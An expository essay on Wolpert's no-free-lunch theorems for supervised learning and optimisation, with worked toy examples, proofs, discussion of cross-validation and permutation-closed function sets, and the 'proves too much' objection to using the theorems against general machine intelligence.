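# The no-free-lunch theorems and the objection that an impossibility argument proves too much

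## Learning problems, search problems and the argument in dispute

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about methods that learn from examples or search for good solutions. Roughly, they show that no such method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert proved the first of them, for learning, in the 1990s, and he and William Macready then proved counterparts for search. Some writers have concluded from these theorems that no machine could be generally intelligent. Their critics reply that the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence, which exists.

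### Learning from examples

Take a commuter who wants to predict whether her morning bus will be late. She goes by two things, the weekday and whether it is raining. Five weekdays and two kinds of weather make ten possible inputs, and each input has one of two outputs, late or on time. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the bus always behaves the same way under the same conditions. The complete list of what it does under each of the ten is the *target function*: the true assignment of outputs to inputs, which the commuter does not know. Another bus route might have a different list. With two outputs for each of ten inputs there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, and each is a possible problem that a commuter might face. (Real buses are less regular, and the theorems also have versions in which an input settles only the probability of each output.)

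The commuter's *training data* are the inputs she has already seen, together with their outputs. A *learner*, or learning algorithm, is a rule that takes such data and returns predictions for inputs not yet seen. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) points out that this definition is broad. It includes a rule that predicts a punctual bus because the last two were late, and a rule that predicts "late" whatever the data, though most people would hesitate to call the second one learning.

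The measure for comparing learners that matters most for these theorems is *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that did not occur in the training data. If the commuter has already recorded what happened on a wet Friday, she can look it up, so a correct answer shows only that she recorded it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, leaves out the seen inputs because credit for reproducing the training data would mislead anyone who wants to know how well a learner generalises. Most of learning theory, however, counts error over all inputs, including the seen ones.

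### Searching for a good solution

Now take a cook with a new oven who wants to bake the best possible loaf. He can choose among ten temperatures and ten baking times, which gives a hundred settings, and he marks each loaf out of ten. Each setting (input) has a fixed mark (output) that he doesn't know, so this is again a target function, although people who work on search mostly call it an objective function or a cost function. He wants to find one setting with a high mark before he runs out of flour, and he doesn't need to learn all hundred marks to do that.

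A *search algorithm* is a rule that chooses which point to try next, given the points tried so far and their values. One example is hill climbing: try the settings next to the current one, move to the best of them, and repeat. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe hill descending, the version for problems where low values are better. They count every neighbour the rule inspects as a try, including those it passes over, so all the loaves the cook bakes for comparison count. They don't count repeats, since baking the same setting again would tell him nothing new. They measure performance by the values found, such as the best mark among the first twenty loaves, and not by running time.

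The cook does not know the marks, but a searcher can also have a full description of the function and not use it. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. All the distances may be given, yet people commonly run the same algorithm on this list that they would run on any other, as if they knew only what kind of problem they had.

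A learner receives a fixed batch of data and has to fill in the rest of the function, while a search algorithm chooses which points to evaluate and has to find one good point. In both cases, performance on points that nobody has looked at yet is what counts.

### Why the data leave the next case open

Suppose that in the commuter's first week the bus was on time from Monday to Wednesday, which were dry, and late on Thursday and Friday, which were wet. The rule "late when it rains" fits all five days and predicts that the bus will be on time on a dry Thursday, but the rule "late on Thursdays and Fridays" also fits and predicts that it will be late. Five of the ten inputs are still unseen, so 2^5, or 32, target functions are consistent with her diary. Of these, 16 make the bus late on a dry Thursday and 16 make it on time. Most people would bet on the rain rule, and they may well be right,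 but their reason (rain slows traffic) comes from outside the diary.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. Each input is one of the 19 whole numbers from 0 to 18, and so is each output. Someone observes that the outputs for 4, 8 and 11 are 4, 8 and 11 respectively, and must predict the output for 0.

Sixteen inputs are unseen, and each could have any of nineteen outputs, so 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations perfectly. Fixing the output for the input 0 leaves fifteen unseen inputs free, so 19^15 of these functions, about 15 quintillion, have that output at 0. The count is the same for every possible output, so each one occurs at 0 in exactly one-nineteenth of the functions that fit the observations.

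The result does not depend on the number nineteen. With n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each possible output, or 1/k of the total. More observations reduce the number of functions that fit, but those that remain are still divided equally among the k outputs at every unseen input.

Almost everyone will nevertheless answer 0, having spotted the function f₁(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues set a rival beside it:

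f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so that outputs stay between 0 and 18. The product is zero at 4, at 8 and at 11, so f₂ matches all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, and f₂ therefore predicts 9 where f₁ predicts 0.

It is surprisingly hard to argue from the data alone that f₂ should be rejected because someone contrived it to fit. Learning theory advises choosing from a small class of functions, because a large class will contain something that fits almost any data by luck. The function f₁ belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members here, while the class of all cubics has 130,321, enough to match three points by accident. This comparison favours f₁, but f₂ also belongs to a class of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, so class size alone gives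 no reason to prefer either function. Probably nobody would pick the second class without having seen the data, but that is a fact about which classes people find natural, and it cannot be derived from the three data points. Preferring the lower power of x is not a safe general rule either. It works disastrously for fitting the step function that is 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs, even though that function is very easy to describe.

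Schoolchildren meet this problem when a teacher asks them to draw a curve through some dots. On a Santa Fe Institute podcast, Wolpert imagines an annoying pupil who demands proof that one curve is right and another wrong, and he sides with the pupil.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it favour some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. The term is neutral. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). The commuter's trust in the rain rule is an inductive bias, and so is a preference for straight lines. The rule that always answers "late" has a very strong bias. In search, hill climbing has a comparable bias, because it works well only where good settings tend to lie next to other good settings.

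### Where the theorems came from

David Hume raised this worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more briefly, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In his example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, and they expect the next such loaf to nourish them too. Hume could find no reasoning that leads from past loaves to the next one without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Ebtekar and colleagues count him among the forerunners of the theorems, along with Nelson Goodman, the twentieth-century philosopher who observed that the same evidence can fit rival regularities equally well.

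In machine learning, the point first appeared as a claim about bias. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists Mitchell in 1980, Cullen Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 as having shown, with increasing rigour, that learning without bias is futile. Wolpert had already published an early version of the result in 1992, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, where he proved that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify any link between how well a learner reproduces its training data and how well it does on other data. On this account, anyone who trains a neural network to fit examples and then relies on it for new cases is making an assumption about the physical universe.

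Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others, with both measured relative to chance. He built on results by Wolpert that he had read in a preprint, which is why his paper came out two years before the one that most people now cite, Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Wolpert showed that for any two learners, under the usual way of counting errors, there are in a precise sense as many target functions on which the first does better as there are on which the second does.

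Wolpert and Macready published the extension to search as a technical report in 1995 and as a journal article in 1997. They proved that hill climbing, averaged over all possible problems, is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending or picking points at random. They opened with the expectation, which most readers would share, that hill climbing should usually beat both.

They called these results "no free lunch" theorems because an algorithm that does well on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on the rest, and to bring out the parallel with the learning results, which already went by that name. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert credits the phrase to the computer scientist David Haussler. By the summer of 2020 the 1997 article alone had more than 10,000 citations. Opinions on the theorems' significance have varied widely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite two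 computer scientists who rank the learning theorems among the most important in their field, and a philosopher, Gerhard Schurz, who reads them as a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism.

### The argument and the objection

The argument against general machine intelligence takes three lines.

1. No method is best on all problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to be a method that is best on all problems.
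3. Therefore general intelligence is impossible.

The first line comes from the theorems. The second is an added assumption that links the mathematics to a claim about actual machines, so it can be called a *linking premise*. Versions of the argument appear in disputes over the dangers of AI, including one by the machine-learning researcher François Chollet in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that some people go further and argue that if general intelligence is impossible, worries about building it are overblown.

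The objection is that the argument would apply to humans just as it applies to machines. A human brain is a physical system too, as Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* puts it. Philosophers say that an argument open to this kind of objection *proves too much*.

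## The theorem for learning from examples

The first line of that argument, that no method is best on all problems, comes from a theorem with a short proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets oatmeal for breakfast every morning and tries to predict, before she eats it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). She knows only how it tasted on earlier days. Three days are enough for the smallest instance of the theorem.

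### Three days of oatmeal

Three days allow 2^3, or 8, possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule must give an answer for each of the seven positions the diner could be in: the first morning, the second morning after T or N, and the third morning after TT, TN, NT or NN. Each position has two possible answers, so there are 2^7, or 128, possible rules.

Three of the 128 appear below. The first predicts that today will be like yesterday, the second predicts the opposite of yesterday, and the third always predicts a tasty bowl. There is no yesterday on the first morning, so we have the first two predict T then. Each entry is the number of wrong predictions out of three.

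| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday | Always tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The rules do well in different places, but every column holds one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3.

The other 125 rules have the same profile. To see why, take any rule and any pattern of successes and failures, for example right, wrong, right. Exactly one history produces that pattern. The first bowl must match the rule's first prediction. Given that bowl, the rule makes a definite prediction for the second day, and the second bowl must contradict it. The third bowl must then match the rule's third prediction. So the eight patterns pair off one to one with the eight histories. One pattern contains no failures, three contain one failure, three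 contain two, and one contains three, which makes the average error

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 4/8 = 1/2.

Hedging doesn't lower the diner's average error. Suppose she may announce a probability p that the bowl will be tasty, and her error is 1 − p if it is and p if it isn't. If she announces 1/2 every morning, her error is 1/2 in all eight histories. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that more cautious rules do very well or very badly in fewer histories, but their average error is the same.

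The calculation gives each history the same weight. That is the same as assuming a *uniform distribution over problems*, in which every possible target function has equal probability.

### Bowls with features

Like the commuter in the bus example, the diner can have features to go by. Suppose she can note the oatmeal's temperature (hot or cold), colour (bright or dull) and smell (reeking or not) before tasting it. This makes eight kinds of bowl. If the kind of bowl determines the taste, a target function is a list of eight verdicts, one for each kind, and there are 2^8, or 256, such lists.

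Say she has tried six of the eight kinds and all six were bad. Four labellings of the remaining two are possible: both bad, only the first tasty, only the second tasty, or both tasty. Suppose her learner predicts that the first will be bad and the second tasty. It makes no errors under one labelling, one error under each of two others, and two errors under the fourth. Any other pair of predictions gives the same error counts, but for different labellings, so every learner's error rate on the untried kinds averages 1/2 over the four labellings.

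The result would be the same however the six bowls had tasted. They could have tasted 64 different ways, and each leaves four labellings of the other two. The average is 1/2 in every group of four, so it is 1/2 over all 256 target functions.

### The proof in general

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the theorem for any number of possible outputs, k. A learner sees the outputs for m inputs from a finite set of n, with m smaller than n, and its error is measured on the rest. For every learner, the average error over all target functions is 1 − 1/k. This result, the *averaged no-free-lunch theorem* for learning, needs only a counting argument to prove.

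1. Fix a learner and fix which m inputs it sees. There are k^n target functions. Sort them into groups, so that two functions belong to the same group if they agree on all m seen inputs. This gives k^m groups with k^(n−m) functions in each.
2. Within a group, the learner receives the same data whichever function is the true one. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that a rule that depends only on the data cannot tell these functions apart, however well or badly it fits what it has seen. It therefore makes the same predictions for all of them.
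3. Pick one unseen input. The learner predicts some output for it and, by the earlier count, a share of 1/k of the functions in the group have that output there. So the prediction is right for that share and wrong for the remaining 1 − 1/k.
4. This holds at each of the n − m unseen inputs. A learner's error on a given function is the average of its mistakes over those inputs, so its average error over the group is also 1 − 1/k.
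5. Every group has the same average, so the average over all k^n functions is 1 − 1/k.

A person who guesses at random is also wrong with probability 1 − 1/k, so nobody does better than guessing on this average. In the earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 18, k is 19, so the average error is 18/19, or almost 95 percent, whether a person answers 0 or 9.

The proof assumes one thing about the learner, that its predictions depend on the training data and on nothing else that varies with the target. A diner no longer meets this condition if a waiter tells him whether an untried bowl is tasty. The choice of training inputs must also be independent of the outputs. If a kitchen always served the tasty kinds first, the diner could infer something about the kinds still to come from the order of serving.

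Wolpert's claim that each of two learners wins on "as many" targets as the other is exactly true for a given set of training data, and we can show this by swapping labels. We start with any target that fits the data. On each unseen input where the learners disagree, if the true output is one learner's answer, we change it to the other's. The new target still fits the data, but the learners' scores are exchanged. Each win for one learner is therefore paired with an equally large win for the other.

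The four labellings of the untried bowls also illustrate Schaffer's conservation law. The learner above has accuracies of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Relative to chance, these are +1/2, 0, 0 and −1/2, which add up to zero. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) quote Schaffer as saying that generalisation "is a zero-sum enterprise". They agree that the law is true but argue that it matters only in a uniformly random universe.

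Schaffer and Wolpert also allowed for noise. Suppose a kind of bowl is tasty only with some probability p. Whoever predicts "tasty" is wrong with probability 1 − p, and whoever predicts "not tasty" is wrong with probability p. If all values of p between 0 and 1 count equally, both error rates average 1/2. Each kind of bowl has its own p, independent of the others, so experience with other kinds doesn't improve the prediction. The result holds however often each input turns up, since the uniform distribution covers only how inputs are labeled.

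### Which ways of scoring the theorem needs

The proof used *zero-one loss*, which counts every wrong answer as one mistake. The equality can fail for other ways of scoring, because step 3 works only if every prediction has the same total loss, summed over all the possible true outputs. With zero-one loss, that total is always k − 1.

Suppose a learner must predict the cook's mark out of ten for an untried loaf, and its loss is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual marks. If all eleven marks from 0 to 10 are equally likely, a learner that always predicts 5 has an average loss of 10, and one that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 35. Always predicting 5 is therefore better on average over all possible problems, without any assumption about ovens. A similar difference arises when some errors carry a larger loss than others. If calling a poisonous mushroom edible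 has a loss of 100, calling an edible one poisonous has a loss of 1, and both kinds are equally likely, then always answering "poisonous" has an average loss of 0.5, and always answering "edible" has an average loss of 50.

This has little to do with learning, since the learner that always predicts 5 ignores its data. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that there are a priori distinctions between learners under quadratic loss, but that each learner still does only as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself. This follows from the proof above, because under the uniform distribution the expected loss of a prediction at an unseen input depends on the value predicted and not on the data that led to it. Shuffling which data lead to which predictions would therefore leave the average unchanged. A learner can gain by making safe guesses, but it gains nothing from looking at the examples.

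### Off-training-set error and the guarantees of learning theory

Scoring only unseen inputs also matters. The more usual measure counts seen inputs too. Wolpert calls it IID error, after the statistical phrase "independent and identically distributed", which here means that the test case comes from the same source as the training data.

The diner has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl. If her next bowl is equally likely to be any of the eight, she errs on average on one kind in eight when she relies on what she remembers, and on seven in eight when she predicts the opposite. On the two kinds she hasn't tried, which are off the training set, both strategies have an average error of 1/2. Wolpert considers off-training-set error the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are less sure when there is noise, because a single bad bowl doesn't settle how often that kind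 is bad, so there is still something to learn about inputs already seen.

Learning theorists have proved many guarantees that appear to contradict the theorem. One concerns *empirical risk minimisation*, the method that takes a fixed list of candidate classifiers (rules that assign an output to every input) and picks the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Its expected IID error exceeds that of the best classifier on the list by at most

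√( ln |F| / 2n ),

where |F| is the number of classifiers on the list and n is now the number of training examples. With a million classifiers and 100,000 examples, this is less than one percentage point. The bound holds whatever the source of the data, provided that the examples are independent draws from it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that the perverse method, which picks the classifier with the *most* training errors, ends up equally close to the worst classifier on the list. Yet by the averaged theorem the two methods are equally good.

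Part of the explanation is that the guarantee's error includes inputs the learner has already seen, while the theorem's error leaves them out. Wolpert gave this answer in the 1990s, and it explains much of the example with eight kinds of bowl. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Forty yes-or-no features make more than a trillion possible inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a 2006 result of Roos and colleagues to show that, if all these inputs are equally likely and the learner sees fewer than a million examples, the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one part in a million. The guarantee and the theorem are then about practically the same quantity.

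The two results are compatible because the guarantee is relative to the list. The learner does nearly as well as the best classifier on the list, however good or bad that one is. Under the uniform distribution, any classifier written down in advance is wrong on about half of a trillion inputs, for nearly every target. Even the best and worst of a million such classifiers perform almost the same as a coin flip. It therefore makes almost no difference which one the learner picks, and both methods score about 1/2.

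Consistency is a different guarantee, about what happens as the number of examples grows without limit. It doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because the theorem applies to a fixed number of examples that leaves some inputs unseen.

Wolpert also used his 1996 results to show that few errors on a large training set do not imply that a learner's off-training-set error is probably small, even if the learner chose from a class with a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the class can fit).

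An extreme case shows why. Suppose the list contains only one classifier, "never tasty", and the diner tries twenty different kinds of bowl out of the trillion and finds them all bad. If every target is equally likely, the chance of such a run is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million, so before tasting any she could reasonably have expected that her tally would not mislead her this badly. Even after this run, the targets that fit her twenty bowls still split evenly between tasty and bad for every other kind. Her expected error on the untried bowls is therefore 1/2, despite a perfect record, a large enough sample and the smallest possible list.

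The guarantee holds the target fixed and is about the data sets that might have come up, whereas the diner has one particular data set and doesn't know the target. In his 2020 chapter Wolpert calls the usual calculation "backwards" for this reason and connects the point to the long quarrel between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians. He also insists that the gap does not close however large the set of inputs is. A small advantage in IID error can come entirely from the seen inputs. Suppose two learners make the same predictions for every unseen input, but one remembers its million examples and the other contradicts them. With a trillion equally likely inputs, the first has the lower IID error on every target, by about one part in a million, but the two tie exactly off the training set.

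### Cross-validation and its opposite

People usually use data to choose among several learners. In *cross-validation*, they split the training data into parts, train each candidate on all parts but one, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have held out each part once. They then choose the candidate with the lowest held-out error and retrain it on all the data. This method seems to have no inductive bias of its own, since it favours whichever candidate predicts well. Wolpert describes it as a formalisation of the scientific method, in which people judge theories by data obtained after they proposed them.

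He asks the reader to imagine two scientists who choose from the same fixed list of favourite learners. The first uses cross-validation. The second uses *anti-cross-validation*, running the same tests but adopting the candidate with the *highest* held-out error. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is itself a learner, a rule that turns a training set into predictions for unseen inputs. By the theorem, the two procedures therefore have the same average error.

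We can check this by hand with the eight kinds of oatmeal. Both scientists choose between two candidates, "always tasty" and "never tasty". Neither candidate changes with training, so its held-out error is the share of the six tried bowls that it gets wrong. The first scientist therefore predicts the majority verdict for the two untried kinds, the second predicts the minority verdict, and both toss a coin after a tie. Their off-training-set errors, averaged over the 28 ways to choose which six kinds they try, are as follows.

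| Tasty kinds among the eight | Number of target functions | Cross-validation | Anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

Cross-validation has the lower error on 74 target functions and anti-cross-validation on 182. But cross-validation wins by larger margins, and the margins on each side add up to 42, so both methods have an average error of exactly 1/2 over the 256 functions. Anti-cross-validation does best when four kinds are tasty and four are not. If the two untried kinds are both tasty in that case, four of the six tried kinds are bad, and going by the majority wrongly predicts that the untried kinds are bad too.

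The table also shows why Wolpert puts "as many" in quotation marks and says the cases must be weighted. Once one averages over the training sets that a single target could produce, the two methods can have different numbers of wins, and only their weighted totals must match. Cross-validation wins by the full margin of 1 on two targets, while its opposite never wins by that much. Wolpert speculates that such "head-to-head" differences might one day supply a reason to prefer cross-validation, but nobody has yet worked one out.

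In the 1990s many people apparently believed that cross-validation was exempt from the theorem. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, used numerical examples to argue that it was not. Goutte (1997), in *Note on Free Lunches and Cross-Validation*, replied that a stricter use of the method does give the expected results on simple examples. This reply matters for what people should do in such cases, but the theorem still applies, because a stricter form of cross-validation is still a fixed rule from data to predictions.

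Wolpert remarks that targets on which anti-cross-validation wins are difficult to produce, but they can be built and are useful in teaching. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) describes artificial data built from the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One set has 256 examples, half true and half false. A naïve Bayes classifier, which weighs each feature separately, never got more than 50 percent of the held-out cases right, however many parts the data were split into. A small neural network got more than 90 percent right when the number of parts was low, but its score fell well below 50 percent as the number rose. For data like these, a low held-out score is a poor guide to whether a method can learn the rule, and anyone relying on one particular split could easily pick the wrong method.

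Few real data sets look like that, and hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation. Wolpert accepts this, but he claims that the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about which problems arise and how they relate to the candidates one is choosing among, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally. He observes that researchers argue about whether to favour smooth functions or short descriptions, but not about the assumption behind held-out tests. Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally unjustified, and their defence depends on what one may ask of a method once somebody has supplied the candidates.

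### What is proved and what people report

According to the theorem, all learners have the same average error on unseen inputs under a uniform distribution. People often report this as the claim that all learners are equally good. Wolpert is partly to blame, since he summed up his results in the 1990s by writing that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average", and "on average" is easy to leave out.

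In the introduction to his 1996 paper, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Wolpert stresses that he is not claiming that "all algorithms are equivalent in practice, in the real world". He is concerned there only with what one can formally verify about a learner without any assumption about the target. Later in the paper he accepts that some algorithms tend to perform better than others in the real world, and he attributes this to a non-uniform distribution of problems.

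In the 2020 chapter he gives a formula for the general case. A learner's expected error depends on how likely it is to make each guess, given the data, and how likely each target is, given the same data. The first describes only the learner and the second only the world. A learner generalises well to the extent that the two match. Under the uniform distribution no learner can match the world better than another, but under most other distributions some can.

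People still misread the theorem. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, says that people in machine learning often cite Wolpert's paper but rarely read it, and that they use it to support the claim that one model can't be best at everything. Loosely, it says, the theorem means that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. That is a fair summary of the main lesson, but the post is too strict about the claim that no model is best at everything. If one learner were at least as good as another on every problem and better on some, its average would also be better, which the theorem rules out. So the averaged theorem implies that no learner beats its rivals everywhere, although one can also prove this without averaging.

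According to Lattimore and Hutter, people often cite the theorems to support a stronger claim, that no general-purpose algorithm exists. The proof above doesn't establish that. It shows that every learner gets the same score across all possible assignments of outputs to inputs, but the overwhelming majority of those assignments have no pattern that anyone could learn. The proof doesn't show how well a learner does on the problems people actually have.

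## The theorem for search and optimisation

Search algorithms, like learners, all have the same average performance over every possible problem. For search, mathematicians have also worked out exactly which smaller sets of problems give the same result, and therefore when we can expect one method to beat another.

### The theorem and its conditions

Wolpert and Macready start from a finite set of points and a finite set of values. An algorithm tries m different points of a function f and obtains a list of m values, d. For any two search algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

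Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible function f. If an algorithm involves no chance, each term is 1 or 0, and the sum counts the functions on which the algorithm obtains the list d. So each list turns up on equally many functions, whichever algorithm one runs. Any score that depends only on the list, such as the best value in it or the number of tries before the first good one, therefore has the same average for all algorithms.

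The condition that the sets be finite is mild, because digital computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Leaving out computing time matters more in practice, because an algorithm that needs a week to pick each point can tie with one that needs a millisecond. The algorithm must also work from the function's values alone, so Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which relies on the costs of partly built solutions. The theorem also excludes methods that follow the function's gradient, as McDermott (2019) notes in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*. But algorithms may make random choices, so the theorem covers random search, which picks each new point without using the values already found.

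The last condition is that no algorithm tries a point twice, and a small example shows why it is there.

### Three oven settings

Suppose the cook has a simpler oven with three temperature settings, each of which gives either a good loaf (1) or a bad one (0). We can write each possible oven as three digits, from the coolest setting to the hottest, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible ovens. In oven 001, for example, only the hottest setting gives a good loaf.

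One cook tries the settings from coolest to hottest. Another starts with the middle setting, tries the hottest next if the loaf is bad or the coolest if it is good, and then tries the one that is left.

| Oven | Coolest upwards: first good loaf | Middle first: results in order | Middle first: first good loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | 0, 0, 0 | never |
| 001 | third | 0, 1, 0 | second |
| 010 | second | 1, 0, 0 | first |
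| 011 | second | 1, 0, 1 | first |
| 100 | first | 0, 0, 1 | third |
| 101 | first | 0, 1, 1 | second |
| 110 | first | 1, 1, 0 | first |
| 111 | first | 1, 1, 1 | first |

Each cook gets a good loaf on the first try in four of the eight ovens, on the second try in two, and on the third in one. In the remaining oven he never gets one. The cook who starts in the middle adjusts to his results, but this gives him no advantage, because his eight lists of results are the same eight that the other cook gets, matched to different ovens. There are twelve strategies (three places to start, then two choices after a bad loaf and two after a good one), and all twelve produce these same counts.

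A cook who forgets which settings he has tried does worse. If he bakes at the coolest setting twice before moving to the middle, he gets his first good loaf on the first try in 4 ovens, on the second in none and on the third in 2. In the remaining 2 ovens, he gets no good loaf in three tries. McDermott points out that any algorithm can avoid repeats by keeping a record of past tries, so little is lost by assuming that algorithms never repeat a try.

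Now suppose the cook knows that the oven is weak, so that if one setting gives a good loaf, every hotter setting does too. Only four ovens fit this description: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A cook who starts at the hottest setting gets a good loaf on the first try in 3 of the 4, and one who starts at the coolest does so in 1 of the 4. On the other four ovens, 010, 100, 101 and 110, these figures are reversed.

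### Why past values are no guide

The proof reuses the count from the commuter's diary. Among the functions that fit the values found so far, each of the k possible values occurs equally often at every untried point. So the next value is equally likely to be any of the k, no matter which point the algorithm chooses or why. Any particular list of m values therefore has probability (1/k)^m for every algorithm.

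Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, compresses this into one line of probability theory. For the value y that comes next,

P(y | past) = Σ P(f(x) = y | past) · P(x | past),

where the sum runs over the untried points x. The first factor describes the world and the second describes how the algorithm chooses. Under the uniform distribution the first factor is 1/k at every untried point, so it comes out of the sum, and the choice probabilities that remain add up to 1. Toussaint calls the theorem "almost trivial" and thinks the hard part is deciding what to make of it. Wolpert and Macready's own proof is longer but has the same core: once one sums over all functions, past performance has no bearing on future performance.

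Return to the cook with a hundred settings and marks from 0 to 10. If all 11^100 functions are equally likely, the chance that at least one of his first twenty loaves gets a ten is

1 − (10/11)^20,

or about 85 percent. That is high, and it is the same for the cleverest strategy and the silliest. In a uniformly random world top marks are scattered everywhere, so searching is easy, but nobody can get better at it. Wolpert and Macready suggest using figures of this sort as a benchmark. If the best value found on a real problem improves no faster than it would on a function drawn at random, one can hardly claim that the algorithm suits the problem.

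### Which sets of problems keep the tie

Search algorithms can also tie when the average covers only some of the possible functions. Wolpert and Macready noticed in 1997 that the tie survives if one ranks the values and averages only over the ways of rearranging them. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved what is now called the *sharpened* theorem, which Igel and Toussaint (2004) state and extend in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if, for every function in the set, the set also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the inputs. The theorem is that, if all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

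The three ovens with exactly one good setting, 001, 010 and 100, form a closed set. A cook who knows he has one of these three knows a lot about his oven, but nothing that helps him choose which setting to try. After one bad loaf, the good setting is equally likely to be either of the other two. What he should expect from the next untried setting depends on the results so far, not on which settings produced them. The same is true for any closed set.

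The set of weak ovens is not closed, since it includes 001 but not 010, so some strategies must differ in their average score on it. For example, one cook tries the coolest, middle and hottest settings in that order, and another tries the coolest, the hottest and then the middle. A cook scores 1 for the results bad, bad, good, in that order, and 0 for anything else. The first cook scores 1 only on oven 001, for an average of 1/4. The second would score 1 only on 010, which isn't in the set, so the second cook's average is 0. The same construction works for any set that lacks a shuffled version of one of its members.

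Closure also settles how long a search takes. If exactly g of n points are good enough, and every arrangement of them is equally likely, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tries up to the first good one as

(n + 1) / (g + 1).

If one of a hundred settings makes the best loaf, every cook needs to bake 50.5 loaves on average to find it, and if four settings tie for best, every cook needs 20.2 on average to find one of them.

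How common are closed sets? Igel and Toussaint (2001) answered this in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. Shuffling a function's values never changes how many inputs have each value. Sort the functions by these tallies, and a closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given tally. With n inputs and k values, the number of possible tallies is the binomial coefficient C(n+k−1, n), so the share of non-empty sets that are closed under permutation is

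(2^C(n+k−1, n) − 1) / (2^(k^n) − 1).

The three-setting oven can have zero, one, two or three good settings, which gives four tallies. So 2^4 − 1 = 15 of the 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed.

| Inputs | Values | Functions | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 255 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 31 | 65,535 | 0.047% |
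| 3 | 3 | 27 | 1,023 | 134,217,727 | 0.00076% |

McDermott objects that the calculation doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies, because it treats the problems people care about as a random draw from all possible sets of functions, and nobody has any reason to think that they are. Any particular set, closed or not, would be extremely unlikely on such a draw. The objection seems right, and it is odd to avoid an unrealistic uniform distribution over functions by assuming another one over sets of functions.

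Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting. In most practical problems, some inputs are neighbours and others are not, and this constrains which functions can occur. Suppose the cook knows only that his oven never has the worst possible mark right next to the best possible one. If an oven has both marks, some ways of shuffling its marks will put them side by side. The set of ovens he thinks possible is therefore not closed under shuffling, and strategies can perform differently on it. Limiting how many separate peaks or valleys a function may have has the same effect.

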